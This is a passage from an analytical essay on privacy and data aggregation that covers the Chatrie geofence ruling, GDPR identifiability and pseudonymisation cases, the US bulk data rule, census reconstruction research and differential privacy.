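The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. Users had to switch Location History on, and by the government's count only about a third of account holders had done so. Kagan was not convinced that they had made a meaningful choice. Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without Location History, but the prompt did not tell them how often or how precisely Google would record their location. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, so the government's rule would also have endangered the privacy of email and photographs.

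The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held it invalid, at least for the second and third steps. The police had initially asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and nothing in the warrant stopped them. They narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but rejected the privacy test. He asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two invades a reasonable expectation of privacy if an officer could have followed him for as long. Kagan's answer is that an officer cannot follow everyone, or go back and follow someone last month. Gorsuch preferred to treat the records as Chatrie's property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete them, and his agreement with Google called them "your information". On this view, a court can find a search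 without counting the hours of tracking or asking how much the data reveal.

Alito dissented. He argued that the line in *Carpenter* was seven days, that two hours of movements centred on a bank could not reveal the whole of anyone's life, and that Chatrie had chosen to share the data. He also called the opinion advisory, because Chatrie would almost certainly lose anyway under the rule that courts may admit evidence police gathered in good faith under a warrant. Google had already moved Location History onto users' devices in 2025, and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with Alito that the Court should not have taken the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had no objection to *Carpenter* or to hearing the case, but she agreed with Alito that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about public movements.

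### A threshold or a category

*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may be the "practical end" of the mosaic theory. If two hours of data are enough for a search, courts will rarely need to ask whether a longer period adds up to one. This seems right for phone location records. The Court rejected a time threshold, as Kerr had asked, but he had also asked it to find no search because Chatrie had opted in. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion "surprising" and said people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

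The concern behind the theory remains, however. Kagan's examples of the rug and the phone booth involve places that the Fourth Amendment already protected, so they cannot explain why it protects location records. She needed *Carpenter* to explain that, and *Carpenter* protected the records because of what the whole of a person's movements can reveal. The Court in effect used mosaic reasoning to decide that these records deserve protection, then stopped requiring the police to have collected a mosaic. Protection now depends on what the database could reveal about a person, even if the police look at very little of it.

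If the police suspected that the scientist who visited the Arctic laboratory was selling its secrets, a seven-day threshold would let them obtain the scientist's phone location for the afternoon of the visit without a warrant. Under a rule that covers all phone location records, they would need a warrant even for five minutes of records, unless there was an emergency. The police can easily tell what this second rule requires, and they cannot get round it by splitting their requests. But it makes a brief and fairly harmless check harder at an early stage, when they may not yet have probable cause.

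Now suppose the police obtain a year of the scientist's bank records instead. Under the 1976 ruling they need no warrant, although the payments may show where the scientist travelled, which doctors the scientist saw and who paid for dinner. Alito made this objection in his dissent, and asked where shopping histories, web searches and payment apps would fall. The police could also combine several kinds of records outside the protected category and learn much of what they would have learned from the phone. This is the mosaic effect in its plainest form, and a category rule does nothing about it. A threshold that counted every kind of data could deal with it, but judges would then face all of Kerr's questions again.

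The mosaic theory may therefore still apply where no category rule does. The Court distinguished *Knotts* without overruling it, so police can presumably still follow a car on public roads for a few hours. A network of licence plate cameras is harder to classify. Each camera captures only a public road, but the combined data may form a searchable record of where most drivers have been, much like the photographs of Baltimore.

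### Data that agencies buy or already hold

Many other apps still collect location data. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect customers' precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them. Police would now normally need a warrant to demand those records. It is less clear whether they need one to learn who typed certain words into a search engine, or whether a geofence warrant can be valid.

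The largest gap concerns data that the government could buy instead of demanding. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell personal information, including location records from phone apps. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that the ruling "tells us nothing" about whether the government can buy such records, even if they reveal more than a warrant would.

Kagan's concern about a government that can look up anyone's movements applies equally if the government pays for the data. But a willing seller is not under compulsion, and it may seem odd to forbid the police to buy what an advertiser can. Ginsburg's reasoning in *Maynard* suggests a reply. People's expectations of privacy depend on what others actually do, and hardly anyone buys a month of a neighbour's location data, even if it is possible.

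For now, agencies mostly regulate their own purchases. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned, in a report made public in 2023, that data for sale about nearly everyone was as sensitive as information that agencies once obtained only by targeting particular people. In May 2024 the director's office issued a framework for commercially available information, with stricter requirements for datasets that contain a substantial volume of identifiable information about Americans, or more than a minimal amount of data about sensitive traits or activities. Before using such data, an intelligence agency should consider why it needs them, where they came from and what safeguards they require. The stricter requirements depend on both the type of data and, roughly, the amount, which seems necessary to address the mosaic problem. But the agency approves its own purchase without asking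 a judge, and the framework does not cover local police.

Agencies can also combine what they already hold. On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered them to eliminate "information silos" and share unclassified data with one another to fight fraud and waste. Aaronson and Moreno, in *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China’s AI Strategy*, argue that a unified dataset would let officials build detailed profiles of Americans and would be easier to hack than separate ones. They cite reports that the White House had chosen the data analytics company Palantir to build it. Palantir has said those reports are incorrect.

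Sharing is useful because an official may need to compare two states' lists to discover that someone is claiming the same benefit in both. The Fourth Amendment cases from *Katz* to *Chatrie* are about how the government obtains information, and they do not establish that combining lawfully held files is a new search. The main limits come from the Privacy Act of 1974, which requires agencies to justify their systems of personal records and restricts how they use them. Aaronson and Moreno think that the unified dataset appears to break federal law. However, the Act has an exception for "routine" disclosures, meaning those compatible with the purpose for which an agency collected the data, and a broad reading would permit a great deal of merging. A month after the order, the administration restricted foreign adversaries' access to bulk data on Americans, including their locations, health and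 finances, so it evidently accepted that such data are dangerous when combined, at least in foreign hands.

The same gap in the law was central to Anthropic's refusal, in February 2026, to let the Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal. In his statement, Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and added that where mass domestic surveillance is currently legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

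The two sides may have meant different things by surveillance, so their statements conflict less than they seem to. The department could use files it already holds and location records it buys to assemble the kind of picture Amodei described, without doing anything courts have forbidden. Four months later, the Court held in *Chatrie* that the government needs a warrant to demand even two hours of location records from a phone company or an app, but it did not say whether buying them requires one.

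## Combination and inference in data protection law

Data protection law, unlike the Fourth Amendment, limits what companies and agencies do with personal information once they have it, including how they combine it with other information.

One of the founding rulings in data protection law concerned a 1983 census in which West Germany planned to ask residents about their work, housing, commuting and religious membership, and to fine anyone who refused to answer. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* noted that computers could store such answers indefinitely, compare them with data from other sources and build "practically complete personality profiles". The judges concluded that it could "no longer be assumed that any data is insignificant". How sensitive an answer is depends on what officials can link it to and what they plan to do with it,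 so an address can be as sensitive as a person's religion.

The German judges rejected the premise of Quist's argument against secret compilations, which was that some items of information have zero value. They recognised a right to "informational self-determination", under which people decide in principle who may have and use their data. Legislators may restrict this right, and so let the state collect data, through a clear and proportionate law that serves an overriding public interest. One reason for the right was that people who cannot tell what officials know about them may stay away from a demonstration.

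The judges upheld most of the census questions. They accepted that nobody can list all the uses of a census in advance, and asked instead for safeguards such as deleting names and addresses. They struck down provisions that let officials correct local registers with census answers or pass individual records to ministries and municipalities. Those records would have had no names but could have included addresses, which a municipality can usually use to find the name. The judges upheld a provision for sharing records with scientists without names or addresses.

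The American case that Ginsburg later cited in *Maynard* began when a CBS correspondent and a press freedom group asked the FBI for the rap sheets of four members of the Medico family. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. A state commission had said that organised crime figures dominated the family's company. The FBI released the rap sheets of three of the men after they died, but withheld Charles Medico's. The requesters wanted only what was already on public record, so they argued that Medico's privacy interest in it was close to zero.

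The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The justices saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The FBI held such summaries on more than 24 million people. According to the opinion, a compilation can affect privacy in a way that "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within".

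Medico stood to lose what the opinion called "practical obscurity", the protection people get from the difficulty of finding scattered records. The Court also made the rule categorical. The FBI may always withhold a private citizen's rap sheet if it holds the sheet only as a compilation and not as a record of the government's own conduct, so judges don't have to work out what a particular sheet would reveal. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but not with such a sweeping rule. Blackmun asked what should happen if the sheet showed that a candidate for Congress had a recent conviction for tax fraud.

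Practical obscurity lasts only while records are hard to search. Companies now sell background checks compiled from court records, and the Freedom of Information Act does not restrict them. The ruling keeps the FBI from compiling such records for the public. But if software can search every courthouse website in an afternoon, the FBI still protects mainly its official confirmation that the list is complete.

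### Two accounts of the harm

Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, called this problem "aggregation" in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), meaning the gathering together of information about a person. Aggregation causes harm because the combined data reveal things the person did not expect anyone to learn when they gave out each piece. The resulting portrait may also be distorted, and others may act on it anyway.

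The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Every social setting has norms about who may share what kind of information, about whom, with whom and on what terms. For example, patients tell doctors about their symptoms in confidence, and doctors do not tell patients about their own. A flow of information that breaks these norms is presumed wrong unless someone shows that it serves the setting's purposes better than the old practice did.

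The two accounts can disagree about the same file. Suppose the scientist who visited the Arctic laboratory starts fainting, and a specialist obtains records from three clinics. Together, the prescriptions, test results and dates point to a drinking problem that no clinic had noticed and the scientist had never mentioned. On Solove's account this is aggregation, and there is a privacy cost even if better treatment outweighs it. On Nissenbaum's there is no violation, because doctors passed medical facts to another doctor, in confidence, for treatment. But if one clinic tells the laboratory's security office about one appointment, Nissenbaum's test condemns it, although nobody has aggregated anything. (Solove would object too, but would call it a breach of confidentiality.)

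Nissenbaum's test is more useful than Solove's concept for deciding who may receive a compilation, but it gives less guidance when a practice is so new that no norms exist, which is often the case with AI. Solove's concept applies to any new technology, but it does not specify how much aggregation is too much.

### Identifiability and who holds the data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an organisation must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used", by the organisation or anyone else, to identify that person directly or indirectly. Under the regulation's preamble, whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. The definition therefore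 covers the mosaic effect, since data that identifies no one by itself can be personal data if someone is reasonably likely to identify a person by combining it with other information.

In *OC v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a press release contained personal data even though it named nobody. The EU's anti-fraud office had announced in the release that it had uncovered fraud in a research grant. The release gave the approximate size of the grant, said that a Greek university had received it, and mentioned that the young scientist in charge had a father who worked there. A journalist worked out the scientist's name. The court reasoned that indirect identification by its nature requires additional information from elsewhere.

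Sometimes one organisation holds data about people and another holds the information needed to identify them. In *Breyer* (2016), German government websites had stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The government did not know who the visitors were, but their internet providers did. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had a legal way to identify the visitors with the providers' help, but not if identification was illegal or took disproportionate effort.

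The Court took this further in a case about the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks. After the collapse of Banco Popular Español in 2017, the SRB invited shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It replaced their names with random codes and sent comments to its adviser, Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled the supervisor's decision.

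In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU set that ruling aside in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). It held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. But pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, do not count as personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to the judgment as quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*. For a recipient such as Deloitte, the answer depends on whether it has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), however, the Court judged the SRB's duty to name recipients from the SRB's own position when it collected the data and knew who the commenters were. The case arose under a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies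 Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR's definitions are identical.

This makes background knowledge part of the legal test, so the same comment can be personal data in one office and not in another. Quist, by contrast, told officials to assume the best-informed reader possible. The difference is partly justified, because an official who publishes a record cannot choose its readers, while the SRB knew who would receive its file. But files also get passed on, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) that pseudonymised datasets often remain realistically identifiable through correlation, enrichment and sharing between organisations.

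Two months after the ruling, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person. Nor would it become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify them. The second rule is a serious weakness, since it would let each organisation in a chain ignore what the next one knows.

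EU governments rejected the new definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they had opposed it since February 2026 and had support from the European Data Protection Supervisor and the board of national regulators. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the regulators' joint opinion also objected to defining personal data by what they are not. The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries, wanted to keep the Commission's version and said dropping it would undermine the effort to simplify the rules.

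On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the governments, agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The European Parliament must settle its own position before the two can negotiate. In *Ranking* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy alone. In December the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in Parliament's largest group had paused its talks. For now the definition is unchanged, and courts will read it in light of the SRB ruling.

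### "Reasonably likely" when linking is cheap

People who wrote the SRB comments might have revealed their identities by describing when they bought their shares, or by repeating phrases they had used online. Suppose a file holds 10,000 such comments and an investigator charges €200 to trace each writer. Tracing everyone would cost €2 million, and few recipients would consider it. If a language model could do it for 20 cents each, the total would fall to €2,000, and a court would have much more reason to call the same file personal data.

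Under the GDPR, organisations should consider technological developments as well as current technology when judging whether data could identify someone. An advisory group of European regulators had already said in its 2007 opinion on the concept of personal data that an organisation planning to keep data for ten years should consider whether someone could identify the people in the ninth year. This was hard to predict in 2007 and is harder now. For published data it is close to impossible, since copies may last indefinitely.

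Even an inexpensive means of identification counts only if it is likely to be *used*. Deloitte was advising on compensation and had no obvious reason to find out who had written what. A contract that forbids tracing the authors and sets penalties for doing so makes it even less likely. Under *Breyer*, organisations can also disregard illegal methods, which is reasonable when the recipient obeys the law. But a contract won't deter a hacker who steals the file, and inexpensive linking makes stolen files more useful.

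AI also makes identification less dependent on motive. An employee might ask a model with web search to summarise the comments, and the model might name an author while checking a detail, even though nobody set out to identify anyone. If ordinary office software often does this, it is hard to argue that the means of identification are not reasonably likely to be used.

If linking records becomes easy enough, nearly all data about people will count as personal. Nadezhda Purtova warned in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that the GDPR's broad definition of personal data could eventually make the law apply to almost everything, with duties too demanding for anyone to meet. This is the business federations' best argument. The relative approach limits the problem by excusing recipients who cannot identify anyone, but AI is reducing the number of such recipients.

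Regulators could at least publish what they currently consider feasible. A March 2026 draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) calls for guidelines on the state of the art in pseudonymisation and on which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used. Companies would have a shared standard instead of each guessing, but only if regulators updated the guidelines as often as AI models improved.

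### Facts that someone inferred

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal sensitive matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Organisations may not process these data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In case C-184/20 the Court of Justice considered whether this protection covers facts that a reader could only infer. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. In 2022 the Court held that the names were sensitive data because a reader could work out someone's sexual orientation from them through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

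The inference does not have to be certain. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024) the Court treated customers' orders from an online pharmacy as health data, even though a customer might have been buying the medicine for someone else. This approach accurately reflects how people learn things, but it has no obvious limit, since a surname can suggest a religion and a grocery order can suggest a pregnancy. Solove argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference has made separate rules for sensitive data unworkable, and that lawmakers should regulate according to harm and risk instead. The German judges took a similar view in 1983, when they made protection depend on how officials would use the census answers.

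California's consumer privacy law explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a company draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, abilities and similar traits. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, advised that consumers can ask to see the inferences a company has made about them, even if it drew them from public records that the law does not protect. The company does not have to reveal how its software works. However, the right to have data deleted covers only what a company collected from the consumer, so a woman who finds out that a retailer has marked her as probably pregnant could have no clear right to make it delete the label.

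Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt want to control the inferences themselves. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) they argued that European law gives people little power over conclusions that others draw about them. In a 2014 case, for example, the Court of Justice let Dutch immigration officials withhold the legal analysis in applicants' files, because it did not count the analysis as the applicants' personal data. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations and which nobody can easily verify, if an organisation uses them for important decisions. Before using one, the organisation would have to explain:

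- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge the inference afterwards.

One objection is that an accurate inference can do more harm than a mistaken one. If an insurer correctly infers a hidden illness, the inference passes the reliability test. The first two requirements could still rule it out, but they depend on what is "acceptable", which people disagree about. The disclosures could also conflict with trade secrets, as Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge. Alicia Solow-Niederman raised a more basic problem for individual rights in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022). A company can infer things about one person from data that other people provided, so control over one's own data offers limited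 protection.

The proposal also assumes an organisation that makes formal decisions about people, such as a bank or an employer. If someone asks a language model whether a neighbour is ill, there may be no decision to challenge, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. The company that runs the model might still have duties, but the neighbour is unlikely to learn that anyone asked.

### The American bulk data rule

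Executive Order 14117, which President Biden signed in February 2024, was meant to stop hostile governments from buying large datasets about Americans. The Justice Department's rule under the order took effect in April 2025. It covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, along with companies and people tied to them. It bars data brokers from selling them bulk sensitive data, and bars most deals that would give them access to bulk genetic data or to the samples it comes from. If a deal would give them access to other bulk data, Americans can still hire them, buy services from them or accept their investment, but only under federal security requirements.

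The rule defines "bulk" by the number of Americans, or American devices, in the data over the previous 12 months:

| Type of data | Covered if the data include more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other "omic" data, such as data on proteins in the body | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
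| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with an advertising ID | 100,000 people |

If a dataset contains several types of data, the lowest applicable threshold governs. The financial records of 5,000 people fall below the limit on their own, but adding fingerprints for a few hundred of them brings the file under the rule. Identifiers count only in certain combinations, so a list of names and home addresses is not covered by itself. Under both provisions, coverage depends on which data appear together as well as on the number of records.

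The thresholds apply even if the seller has anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted the data. The test in European law is what a particular recipient is likely to do, while the American rule is based on the assumption that these recipients will find a way to identify people. Quist's expert reader is based on the same assumption, which is more reasonable for a foreign intelligence service that has stolen databases to compare with the data than for an accounting firm.

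Government-related data has no threshold, because even a small dataset can be dangerous depending on who is in it. This category includes precise location data from any of more than 700 listed areas, such as military sites, and sensitive personal data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent federal employees or contractors, or to former senior officials. One soldier's movements around a listed base are enough to qualify.

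The thresholds are partly arbitrary. In its first public notice, the department considered thresholds for health data from 1,000 to a million people. But exporters can count the people in a dataset far more easily than they can estimate what an adversary might infer from it. The rule also adds up transactions between the same two parties over 12 months, so a broker cannot avoid it by selling one buyer the locations of 900 devices every week. The 12-month period is a workable answer to one of Kerr's questions about police tracking, namely how long someone must wait before the count starts again.

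Sales to different buyers are harder to regulate. Two Chinese companies could each buy the locations of 900 phones and give both files to the same ministry. The rule prohibits transactions made to evade it, but an American seller who doesn't know about the other sale isn't evading it. A limit on the number of missile silos in a single list would have the same flaw.

Thresholds also do little to prevent inference. A dataset of 80 people's genomes is below the limit even if all 80 belong to families of interest to a foreign government. Information lawfully available from public records or widely distributed media does not count, although an adversary can combine it with whatever it buys. The exception for government employees is narrow because it depends on how the seller markets the data. If a broker sells the movements of 900 phones without mentioning government workers, the buyer can still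 look for phones that stay at a federal office during the day.

If the Arctic laboratory is not on the list of protected areas, a broker can sell the movements of the few dozen phones that visit each week. But the list is public, so adding a laboratory that seemed to do only routine research would reveal to a foreign reader that the government thinks its visitors are worth protecting.

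## How privacy loss from many releases is measured

The American bulk data rule is based on the number of people in a dataset because exporters cannot easily tell what an adversary would infer from the data. Computer scientists have found a better measure for one part of that problem. It lets them limit how much a whole series of releases reveals about any one person in the data.

Suppose the Arctic laboratory publishes its average salary every month. In May it has 40 employees, who earn $81,000 on average. In June it hires one more, and the average rises to $82,000. Neither average alone reveals what anyone earns. But the salaries add up to 40 × $81,000 = $3,240,000 in May and 41 × $82,000 = $3,362,000 in June, so if nobody else's pay changed, the new employee earns $122,000.

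Statisticians call this differencing. The common precaution of publishing averages only for large groups fails here because each average covers at least 40 people. An official who checked the June figure without the May figure would find nothing wrong.

### How many facts single out one person

One bit of information halves a list of candidates. The United States has about 330 million people, or about 2^28.3, so singling out one of them takes about 28.3 bits. A person's sex supplies roughly one bit, and a full date of birth many more. Cook estimates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that ZIP code (the American postcode), sex and date of birth together supply about 29.7 bits.

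That is more than enough in theory, but some people will share all three by chance. If 330 million people were randomly assigned to 2^29.7 equally likely combinations, about 68% of them would have a unique combination.

The best-known estimate is higher. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated from 1990 census data that these three facts probably made 87% of Americans unique, or 216 million of 248 million people. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a list of 54,805 voters. The list covered five ZIP codes, two sexes and about a century of birth dates, which makes 365,000 possible combinations. Anyone who matched it to medical records that included these three facts but no names could find out many voters' diagnoses.

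In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the exercise with 2000 census data and got 63%. Hayes (2014) reproduced the 87% with rough arithmetic that assumed 5,000 people of each sex in every ZIP code, but warned that real populations are less even, so people in large age groups and crowded areas are harder to single out. That makes the lower figure easier to believe, though even at 63% most Americans would be unique.

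Far fewer people can be identified when the data give their location less precisely. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, Sweeney's figure falls from 87% to 53% if the data give a person's town instead of the ZIP code, and to 18% if they give only the county.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

Differencing recovers one number from two averages. With enough statistics, someone can recover a whole database, because each exact statistic is an equation that the underlying records must satisfy. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that an outsider can reconstruct nearly all of a database that gives too many answers too accurately. In their setting, preventing this requires errors in the counts of at least around the square root of the number of people, or about 100 for a database of 10,000.

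The US Census Bureau later tried this on its own publications. It had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them about single census blocks, which can have just one resident. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 table sets to rebuild individual records of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

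One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, so the researchers could easily reconstruct his record by combining three tables. The first showed that the resident was white, the second that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and the third that he was not Hispanic. For larger blocks, the researchers used software to search for a set of records that would produce all the published totals.

With age sorted into 38 groups, only one set of records fitted the tables in 70% of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An outsider could confirm this without seeing any confidential data. The researchers had earlier used 32 tables and found unique solutions for 82.9 million people. Adding two tables about race raised that number by 14.3 million, though an official who read those two tables would have seen only ordinary counts.

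Muralidhar (2022) had objected to an earlier version of this work, arguing in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables. The later paper answers this objection for the 97 million, and calculates that across the whole country no other reconstruction that fits the tables could differ from its own in more than 20.1% of records. However, the reconstructed file did not exactly match people's answers, because the bureau had swapped some households' records between locations before making the tables, to protect those households.

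The researchers then matched the reconstructed records to commercial lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and used the matches to infer each person's race and ethnicity. These inferences were right 41.2% of the time. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, and separately Paul Francis, had objected that guessing could do about as well. The bureau's figures support this objection. On average, the attack did slightly worse than assigning each person the most common race and ethnicity on their block, which was right 45.9% of the time.

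Abowd and colleagues reply that the average does not show the risk to the most vulnerable people. In blocks with only one solution, they looked at residents who were the only person of their sex and age group in the block and who differed from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity. For these people, the attack was right 95.4% of the time, while guessing the most common answer was right 3.3% of the time. With more accurate lists taken from the census itself, the simulated attacker made about 2.4 million attempts on this group and was right in 95.2% of them.

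The critics' objection therefore discredits the national success rate but not the finding about this group. The group is only about 1% of the population, and many of its members would not consider their race a secret. The researchers suggest that other tables could expose more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted, but did not test this.

Their argument depends on a distinction between learning about a community and learning from someone's own census form. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified only as white. A stranger could therefore confidently guess a resident's race, even if that resident had never returned the form. The researchers count an inference as a breach only if it depends on the person's own record having been in the data, so they measure how much that one record adds to what can be inferred.

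### Differential privacy

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith turned this comparison into a definition, called differential privacy. Suppose D and D′ are two databases that differ in only one person's record, M is a procedure that publishes something from a database with some randomness added, and S is any set of possible results. In the version now in common use, M is differentially private if

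Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of databases and every S. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) is the limit on privacy loss, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for results that break the limit. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with someone's record as without it. If ε is 10, a result can be 22,000 times as likely, which is hardly any protection.

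The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. Suppose the Arctic laboratory treats any salary above $200,000 as $200,000 and sets ε at 1 for each month's average. With a standard kind of noise, the published averages would typically be off by about $5,000. Anyone trying to work out the new employee's salary by differencing would be off by about $300,000 on average, too much for the estimate to be useful. A laboratory with 4,000 employees would need only about $50 of noise for the same protection, because each salary has less effect on the average.

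This guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows. Even someone who knows every other employee's salary learns little about the last one. A statistician using differential privacy therefore does not have to guess what else an adversary might hold, as officials applying the mosaic argument do.

Quist's arithmetic is also correct under this definition. If ε and δ are both zero, the published result does not depend on the person's record, so any number of such results reveal nothing about it. Quist's zeros were wrong because a record that looks harmless by itself can still be useful to someone who has another one.

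### Adding up the losses

Composition is the rule for combining the privacy losses of several releases. In its basic form, the losses simply add up. If an agency publishes 100 statistics about the same people, each with ε = 0.1, the total is at most

100 × 0.1 = 10.

This is a worst case, in which every release gives away as much as it can in the same direction. The noise usually prevents that, because some results make it look more likely that a person's record is in the data and others make it look less likely. Advanced composition takes this into account. For k releases, each with privacy loss ε, the total is at most

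ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

If δ = 0.00001, the 100 releases come to

0.1 × √(200 × 11.51) + 10 × 0.105 ≈ 4.80 + 1.05 = 5.85,

or about 5.9. In return for a small allowance δ, the maximum ratio between the probabilities falls from about 22,000 to about 350. The same statistics now come with a much better guarantee, although nobody has changed the noise. For fewer than 29 such releases, basic addition gives the lower total.

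With a privacy budget, an agency sets a limit on total privacy loss in advance and counts each release's loss against it. An official who wants to publish another table has to check how much of the budget remains, but doesn't have to imagine how the table might combine with every earlier one. When the budget runs out, the agency must stop releasing data or raise the limit openly. Unlike the thresholds in the bulk data rule, this limit doesn't depend on who receives each release, so nobody can get around it by splitting the data between two buyers.

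Someone must still judge how large the budget should be, because mathematics cannot determine how much privacy is worth giving up for better statistics. Someone must also keep a single account of the privacy loss from all releases. If two offices publish from the same records and each uses a budget of 5, the total loss may be 10, even if neither office knows about the other.

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, the attack's success rate among the people most at risk fell from about 95% to 22%, close to the 21% an attacker would get by guessing at random in proportion to the races and ethnicities on the block. Swapping the records of half of all housing units left the success rate above 76%.

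The Census Bureau can no longer use this method for new publications. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. They must instead publish less detail, for example by rounding numbers or grouping ages, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. The ban does not affect the published 2020 results. The Census Bureau plans to show users a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

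Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters consider the permitted methods more transparent and easier to understand. The bureau says that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. Those concerns are reasonable, since a town of 300 people may care about an error of ten, but without noise such a town would probably get a vaguer number or none. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Beth Jarosz says that neighbourhood data are at risk and that data on rural communities may become unpublishable. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), APDU, a data users' group, blames the order for an indefinite delay to data from the American Community Survey, the bureau's large yearly survey.

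Publishing less detail protects people, as Sweeney's figures for towns and counties show, but exact figures for large groups still allow differencing. If one table counts residents aged 20 to 29 and another counts those aged 20 to 30, subtraction gives the number aged 30. Staff can avoid this by using the same age groups everywhere, but they have to check for such overlaps themselves because they have no running total of privacy loss to rely on. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines makes the broader point that banning a useful tool does not remove the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

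### Training a model with a privacy guarantee

A developer can treat training a language model as one very large release whose published result is the model's weights. At each step of training, the algorithm calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights. To protect privacy, the developer shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that no example can have much influence, and then adds random noise to the combined change. The developer can then use a version of composition to add up the privacy loss over all the steps.

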